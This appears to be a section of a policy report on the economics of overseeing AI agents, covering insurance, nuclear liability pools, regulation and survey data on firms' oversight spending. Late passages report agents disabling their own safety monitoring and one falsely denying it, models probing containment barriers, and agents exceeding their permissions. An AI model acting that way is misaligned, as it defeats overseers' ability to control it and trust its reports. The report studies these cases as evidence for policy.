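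Insurers must file such forms with state regulators before using them. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarises an analysis of more than 40,000 forms filed between January 1 and April 21. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of a firm's main policy. Regulators had approved more than 41% of the exclusions and rejected less than 1%, mostly because they were vaguely defined or too broad. But an insurer may never use a form it files, or may add it only to risky customers' policies.

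These exclusions probably do not matter much to the example firm, because a payment to the wrong supplier would more likely fall under cyber, crime or professional liability insurance than under general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and property damage.

Insurers could also make firms more careful by excluding agents from cover. Under silent cover, the premium doesn't depend on oversight. If silent cover paid for all of outsiders' losses, the example firm would spend $347,000 on oversight. If the insurer excluded agents, the firm would again have its own $20m at risk and would spend $532,000, but outsiders would collect at most $10m of their $40m in losses.

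Insurers are cautious partly because one fault can hit many customers at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty vision system on a production line, which could turn one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If an insurer covered 1,000 firms for $10m each, a fault in a model they all used could cost it $10bn. Insurers therefore exclude large outages at model providers and keep limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers share data and standards.

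Some insurers explicitly cover AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI into their main commercial policies, while American insurers focus on excluding it. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, after a similar move by Beazley.

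Specialist insurers come closest to Shavell's insurer, which can observe how much care a customer takes. AIUC has auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and it bases the price on how safe the agent proves to be (Fortune, 2025). Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10m, plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that runs the monitor itself doesn't have to rely on the customer's description of the monitoring.

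Ordinary underwriters see much less. Trout and colleagues want them to replace annual questionnaires, which firms fill in themselves, with audits, simulated attacks and regular tests. Trout and colleagues cite a survey where nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had mature governance for autonomous agents. The surveys covered different firms, and good underwriters turn away bad risks, but Trout and colleagues doubt that these two facts explain the whole gap. The broker Lockton expects that agents making transactions on their own will change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

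### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Cyber insurers have had more than 20 years to link premiums to how well customers protect themselves, and for most of that time they did it poorly. A 2019 study by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined more than 200 cyber policies filed with US regulators. It found that some insurers adjusted prices for a customer's security controls, but many charged a flat rate or relied on crude measures such as revenue and industry. In 2021 RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

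Cyber insurers became stricter after heavy losses from ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's computers and demand payment. US cyber insurance prices more than doubled during 2021, and many insurers began refusing customers that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The requirement probably led many firms to adopt it, though they might have done so anyway after seeing other firms attacked.

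The broker Marsh McLennan later compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Firms that had hardened their systems, for instance by removing unnecessary functions and access, were more than five times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Firms that used multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, even when they used it for all sensitive access. These are correlations, and careful firms tend to have several controls at once. Still, the results suggest that the control an underwriter can check most easily may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

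Insurance has a better record in anaesthesia. According to Trout and colleagues, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims, worked out what had gone wrong and recommended better practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment accounts for part of that fall. Anaesthetists had an advantage over firms that use AI agents, because a lesson from one operating theatre stayed useful in others for years.

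### The nuclear liability pool

When private companies considered building nuclear power plants in the 1950s, insurers could not cover the worst accident and utilities refused to invest without cover. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. In its present form, the Act sets up two layers of compensation:

- The operator of each large nuclear plant must buy $500m of private liability insurance.
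- If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the roughly 95 reactors in the pool must each pay up to about $158m per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed. They pay in yearly instalments.

The two layers together provide about $16bn, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress would decide how to compensate victims for damage above the cap. No accident has yet used the second layer. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71m.

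The pool gives an owner little direct reason to look after its own reactor. The owner of a single reactor owes the same $158m whether the accident happens at its own plant or another owner's. If it prevents an accident that would exhaust the pool, it saves itself $158m in these charges and saves the other owners nearly $15bn. The cap weakens its incentive further, because the owner pays nothing towards harm beyond $16bn. The pool does give owners a strong reason to check on one another, but this makes them more careful only if they can see and influence what happens at other plants.

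They gained that ability after Three Mile Island, when the industry set up INPO, whose members inspect one another's plants. According to Trout and colleagues, its inspections also affect the premiums operators pay to NEIL, a mutual insurer that covers damage to their own plants. Serious incidents have since fallen sharply. The pool explains only part of that decline, since regulators also tightened their rules, and owners have their own reason to prevent accidents that can destroy a plant worth billions.

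A similar pool would suit AI developers better than deployers. A few companies build the leading models, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. If a $16bn pool had five members, each would pay $3.2bn, so a developer would pay a fifth of the cost of its own accident instead of about 1%. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for developers and government cover for disasters costing more than about $50bn, which they consider too large for private insurers.

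The comparison is weaker for inspection. A reactor stays in one place under one licence for decades, while a developer may replace its models several times a year. Most US utilities did not compete for one another's customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete fiercely, and an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets. Deployers are too numerous and too different to inspect one another, although a developer that hosts their agents could observe much of what those agents do. Shavell notes that holding one company liable for harm caused by another can increase care if the first can observe the second, as a developer might observe its deployers.

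### What a regulator has to observe

Regulators can also act without insurers. The table compares three ways of doing so.

| Instrument | What the regulator must observe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Whether the firm has the required oversight | Firms buy what inspectors count, even if it prevents little |
| Incident reporting | Whether the firm reports what it finds | Firms that detect less have less to report |
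| Fine after an incident | The harm and who caused it | Firms hide incidents or can't pay |

Suppose a regulator requires the example firm to spend $900,000 on a list of controls, but each dollar spent on them reduces risk only as much as 30 cents of well-chosen oversight. The controls are equivalent to $270,000 of well-chosen oversight. If the firm owes outsiders nothing, it will add only $77,000 of its own, to reach the $347,000 of useful oversight it would have chosen anyway. It then spends $977,000 a year, and its agents are no safer than they were without the rule. The rule reduces risk only if a dollar of listed controls is worth more than about 39 cents of well-chosen oversight. At 60 cents, the risk falls from 4.5% to 3.1%.

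Regulators can reduce this problem by testing results instead of counting controls. Trout and colleagues compare this to measuring a car's braking distance rather than asking whether it has brakes. For agents, an inspector could plant dangerous actions and require the monitor to catch a certain share of them. The tests would have to stay secret and change often. Otherwise, a developer could train its monitor to pass them without making it better at catching other dangerous actions.

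Incident reports can also mislead because firms with better monitoring may catch more incidents. If one firm's agents take 10 harmful actions and its monitors catch nine, while another's take 20 and its monitors catch four, the first firm will report more than twice as many incidents even though its agents are safer and its oversight is far better. If reports lead to fines, firms also have a reason not to look for incidents. Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a separate database of voluntary, anonymous reports, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. Such reports would help insurers and standard-setters even if they were useless for ranking firms.

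If the regulator traces only half of all incidents, the example firm's fine for causing one would have to be $80m to reflect $40m of harm, but the firm has only $20m. A fine for inadequate oversight can be much smaller. Meeting a well-designed $900,000 standard would cost the firm $306,000 more a year than its private optimum, so if inspectors visit one year in ten, a fine just above $3.06m would make complying cheaper. The firm could pay that, so this kind of fine can work on judgment-proof firms, but the regulator must be able to recognise bad oversight before an incident happens.

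### Which laws require oversight now

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, but they apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, developers must design systems for these uses so that people can understand them, guard against trusting them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

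These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus move them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer that breaks them will face fines of up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two.

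An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties may never apply to the example firm. Where they do apply, an inspector can easily confirm that a firm has appointed and trained a reviewer, but will find it much harder to determine how many mistakes that reviewer misses.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks. Developers of such models must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so an agent that only costs outsiders money would usually not count. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, which is small for a large developer.

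California's privacy rules affect ordinary deployers more directly. From January 2027, firms that let software make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, must tell those people and in many cases let them opt out. A firm can avoid these duties if a person who understands the software's output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision. This gives firms a reason to keep a reviewer, but also to keep one who approves almost everything.

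### Small firms and outdated methods

Minimum standards often have a fixed cost, which burdens small firms most. Suppose a firm's agents would cause expected losses of $200,000 a year without oversight, including losses to others. The firm's best oversight budget is $41,000, which brings the total cost of oversight and remaining losses to $183,000. If the agents earn $250,000, they are worth running, with a net gain of $67,000 a year. A compulsory audit that cost $100,000 and found nothing new would make the firm give them up, and society would lose that gain.

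It isn't always bad when small firms leave, though, as the Texas bonding rule for oil producers showed. Small firms are more likely to be unable to pay the damages they owe, so exempting them all would remove the rules where liability works least well. It makes more sense to base the minimum on what an agent can access, since even a tiny company's agents may have access to many clients' systems.

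Rules can also force firms to keep using methods that have stopped working. If a law had required a person to approve every action of a coding agent, firms would have had to keep paying for reviewers even though an automated monitor caught far more of the dangerous commands than reviewers did in Anthropic's experiment. The EU's wording avoids this by requiring that people be able to intervene, without requiring them to approve each step.

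Standards with general wording give firms little guidance. Trout and colleagues compare how four voluntary standards deal with agents that make things up. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, lists specific safeguards and requires the agent to pass outside tests. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention the problem and leaves firms to define their own checks, so a firm can choose ones that are easy to pass. AIUC-1 is easier to enforce but needs constant revision, while ISO 42001 lasts longer.

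Legislators could write the required result into law and leave the methods to a standard that experts revise every few months. Insurers have helped set such standards before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and governments later wrote its standards into law. The body that maintains the standard needs some independence from the firms it certifies. AIUC writes its standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns money when an applicant passes. It also loses money when a certified agent causes a claim, but only on the share of the risk it keeps.

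## What firms spend on oversight today

Insurers and regulators have little direct evidence of what firms spend on overseeing AI agents. Official statistics mostly count the firms that use AI rather than measure what they spend on overseeing it. The main alternative is surveys of managers about their own companies. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell AI, security software or consulting, so they benefit when firms worry about their controls.

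### Budgets

AI accounted for 14.5% of IT spending in 2025 and should reach 24.9% by 2027, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026). IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 technology executives at organisations with average yearly revenue of $14.4bn. IBM gives no separate figure for oversight, and many of these executives probably couldn't supply one, since 85% said they lacked a full real-time view of their AI spending.

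Other surveys measure priorities instead of amounts. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500m in revenue, and 47% said their company was investing heavily in security, privacy, governance and compliance, a larger share than for any other kind of AI spending (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The consultancy Avanade appears to be the sponsor, since Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) describes an Avanade report based on the same number of people.

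In a survey by the security company DNSFilter, 40.3% of respondents said their next dollar of security spending would go to AI security and governance, and 25.5% said it would go to cloud security (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control*). About three quarters had a larger security budget than a year earlier.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked 107 enterprises about the software they use to coordinate agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 31% were investing most in monitoring and debugging, and 30% in security and permissions. A month earlier, the most common answer had been tools for building workflows. Part of that change may be chance, because the sample is small.

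These results show how many firms gave each answer, but not how much they spend. A firm can name monitoring as its largest purchase and still spend only $10,000 on it. The results do suggest that most large companies don't treat oversight as an afterthought.

There is little evidence on how firms set such budgets, and the best of it concerns ordinary cyber security. In *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* (2018), Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues found that firms spent more when they treated cyber security as an important part of their internal controls over financial reporting. US law requires listed companies to maintain such controls. Budgets may therefore depend partly on what accountants examine, which may not be what most reduces the expected loss.

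### What agents do without review

For each of the five categories of AI in the Vanson Bourne survey, more than half of respondents said their team's systems could either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The share ranged from 54% for tools that generate text or code to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents.

Under this question, an agent that sends routine reminders within strict limits would count the same as one that pays every supplier unsupervised. The answers also don't show what share of agents' actions goes unreviewed, because a firm whose agents skip review for 5% of their actions would give the same answer as one whose agents skip it for 95%.

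In a separate survey between April and June, IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics questioned 1,667 executives responsible for their companies' AI. Of these, 48% said that agents start and carry out actions across workflows. While 73% had defined where human oversight was non-negotiable, only 61% said that their rules about which decisions AI may make were clear and consistently applied. So at least some firms have decided where humans must oversee AI without making sure that their agents keep to those limits.

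Data on what people actually do are scarcer and come mainly from programming. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that rate doesn't measure how often they read a request before accepting it. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of respondents believed that their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability.

### Access and the ability to stop an agent

Firms seem to know less about their agents' access than they think. SecurityBrief UK reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access their tasks required. The rest relied on broad permissions, reviewed occasionally or never. At least 61% were therefore confident without limiting access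 this way. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* adds that only 34.2% of organisations check whether an agent has permission when it tries to act.

The Cloud Security Alliance published several surveys on agents in 2026, most of them sponsored by a security company. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which the access-control company Aembit distributes, reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Only 15% worked at organisations with no agents in production, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. The Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Such a firm's logs may not show which agent made a bad payment, or whether an agent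 made it at all.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found in a survey that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, sponsored the survey. The figure doesn't measure what those agents could access, and an unknown agent that can log in to the payroll system is far more worrying than one that summarises public web pages.

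There is less evidence on whether firms can stop their agents. In VentureBeat's survey, 21% of enterprises had only after-the-fact monitoring, such as logs, to control what their agents spent on computing. With a sample of 107, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Organisations with at least 10,000 employees did little better than the rest, at 18% against 23%. The question concerned computing bills, however, and a firm that can't cap an agent's bill may still be able to stop the agent by cancelling its passwords.

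IBM's survey of AI executives identified a "high-impact" group whose AI projects succeeded more often. That group was nearly four times as likely as other firms to say that it could quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. Even if the whole group said so, the share among other firms would be at most slightly above a quarter. Many of those other firms could presumably still stop an agent if they accepted some disruption.

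### How far to trust the answers

In a DNSFilter survey of IT staff, only 0.5% said that employees used more than ten AI tools for work. Over two business days in August, 15.2% of the organisations whose traffic DNSFilter handles connected to more than ten AI vendors, about 30 times that share. The people surveyed don't necessarily work at those organisations, and a connection can come from an AI feature inside another program rather than from a tool that employees chose. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that many IT departments underestimate how much AI they have to oversee.

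Surveys also differ widely on how often something goes wrong. The Token Security survey had a sample of 418, according to The Paypers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) had a sample of 445, according to its sponsor Zenity (2026), another company that sells security for agents. For IBM, the polling company Censuswide surveyed executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026).

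| Survey | Who answered | What their organisation had experienced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An incident related to an AI agent in the past year | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% |
| The same | The same | An agent exceeding its intended permissions | 53% |
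| SecurityBrief UK | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Nordqvist | 3,221 executives | An AI-related incident reaching the board or senior leaders in the past year | 80% |

The Cloud Security Alliance published its 65% and 47% figures within a week of each other. Both cover incidents with agents over a year, so the difference must come from how the questions were worded or from who answered. Neither figure is precise enough to use in a formula for the oversight budget.

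IBM's technology study (2026) is more useful because it counts incidents, which it defines as cases where "an unintended and/or harmful occurrence required human correction". The average organisation ran about 1,200 agents and had 54 incidents in a year, or roughly one for every 22 agents. About nine of the 54 (17%) took more than four hours to contain. Of these serious incidents, 37% exposed data or breached security, and 33% caused failures that spread from one system to another. A few firms with hundreds of incidents could have pulled the average well above what a typical firm saw.

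### What developers disclose

The leading developers publish more than deployers do about how their oversight works, but they don't publish what it costs in dollars. Besides its 20% figure for monitoring compute, OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also reports that its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

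A fast halt helps only if someone orders it, and people may depend on a monitor to alert them when they should. In October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. A firm that counts how many of its agents have monitors should also check that the agents can't switch them off.

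Outsiders can rarely test what a developer says about its own oversight. One exception is *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals the developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

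METR mainly credited the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

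If a model can't do much catastrophic harm, spending more on monitoring prevents little of it, so modest monitoring may have been enough in July. But the same monitoring could be far from enough for a more capable model, and a developer that can't detect the rise in risk won't know when to spend more. The review also gives outsiders a reason to trust less in what developers publish about their own monitors, although it examined only one company.

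### Whether firms spend too little

None of these surveys measures how much another dollar of oversight would reduce expected losses. *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and only 38% had an AI governance programme. The second figure doesn't show how well firms oversee their agents, because a programme may be little more than a policy document, and firms without one may still tightly restrict their agents' access.

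Incident counts alone don't show whether a firm spends too little on oversight, because that also depends on what the incidents cost. Suppose two firms both report IBM's average of 54 incidents, nine of them serious, and each could prevent a quarter of its minor and serious incidents by spending another $300,000 a year. A minor incident costs either firm $1,000. If a serious incident costs the first firm $50,000, the extra oversight would save it about $124,000, and the firm is right not to buy it. If a serious incident costs the second firm $250,000, the extra oversight would save it about $574,000, and the firm is spending too little.

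Managers' worries are even weaker evidence. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, but agreeing with that doesn't commit a firm to spending anything. "Better" might also mean faster, since the same share said AI projects needed quicker authorisation.

Spending on oversight can grow more slowly than AI adoption even at a firm that budgets the right amount. In IBM's technology study, 77% of executives said that adoption was outpacing their governance. The executives surveyed expected to have 38% more agents by 2027. If the example firm's expected loss without oversight also rose by 38%, its private optimum would rise by only about 23%, from $347,000 to $425,000, because the same monitors and logs would protect against more losses.

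There is also evidence that oversight is already a substantial burden on firms. In IBM's survey of AI executives, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance delayed action based on AI. A survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, found that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project at 96% of respondents' organisations, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). These delays suggest that firms are not ignoring the risks.

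The delays don't prove that firms spend too much on oversight, or that they spend enough. One slow review in a year would place a firm among the 96%, and the time may go to the wrong things. A firm that holds up a project for six weeks while a committee reads documents, then launches it with no quick way to stop the agent, would be spending heavily on oversight for little protection.

IBM argues that firms can avoid this trade-off by building controls into their systems instead of relying on manual review. It scored firms on seven features, including access controls, activity monitoring, and ways to override an agent and undo its actions. Compared with firms relying on manual governance, those with built-in control had 25% fewer incidents, ran 16 times as many agents and had 18% higher operating margins.

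Taken at face value, that would mean about 95% fewer incidents per agent, which seems too large a drop for oversight alone to explain. Firms that run 16 times as many agents probably differ in many other ways, such as how good their engineers are or how risky their agents' tasks are. IBM presents the results as associations, and EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about IBM's survey of AI executives. IBM also sells AI systems and advice on running them.

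The strongest sign that firms underspend is probably the gap between how much control they think they have over their agents and how much they actually have. A firm that wrongly believes its agents have minimal access will underestimate what tighter access would save, and one that doesn't know an agent exists can't have decided how closely to watch it. Both are mistakes about the firm's own interest, so they suggest it spends less on oversight than would best serve that interest. Listing agents and removing unused permissions are also cheap compared with human review. But the surveys can't show how much loss these mistakes cause, and they contain almost nothing about harm to outsiders.

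### The data that would show a shortfall

Researchers could start by matching each firm's spending on oversight with its losses over several years, but a simple comparison would mislead them. Firms often spend more after an incident, as the companies in Gordon and colleagues' four case studies did after their breaches, and firms with riskier agents have reason to spend more from the start. Firms that spend more could therefore have more incidents even if all their spending was effective.

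A rule that raises oversight in some firms but not others avoids this problem, as the Texas bonding rule did for oil wells. Suppose average yearly losses, including harm to outsiders, fall from $1m to $700,000 at covered firms and from $1m to $900,000 at similar uncovered firms. The rule then prevented $200,000 of losses a year per covered firm. If it made each of those firms spend an extra $100,000 a year on oversight, each extra dollar saved $2 on average. If returns decline as spending rises, the first extra dollar saved at least $2, so the firms had been spending less than the social optimum.

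Firms may also have been spending less than was in their own financial interest, depending on who would have borne the losses. If only $80,000 of the $200,000 would have fallen on the firm, the full increase costs it $20,000 more than it saves, though a smaller increase might still have paid for itself.

The EU may soon provide such a test. Its oversight duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit start in December 2027, and they will not cover many similar agents that do other office work. The comparison would be less clear if some firms prepared early. Researchers would also need to measure what firms bought, since some may respond mainly by producing paperwork.

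Researchers would also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the firm's own monitors, because better monitors find more incidents. They could use insurance claims and complaints from outsiders, but these are rare. At the example firm, moving from the private to the social optimum cuts the yearly risk of a serious incident from 4.5% to 2%. Researchers would need about 800 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size within a year. Dangerous actions that a monitor blocks are much more common, so a study that counted those could use far fewer firms, as long as they all had the same monitor.
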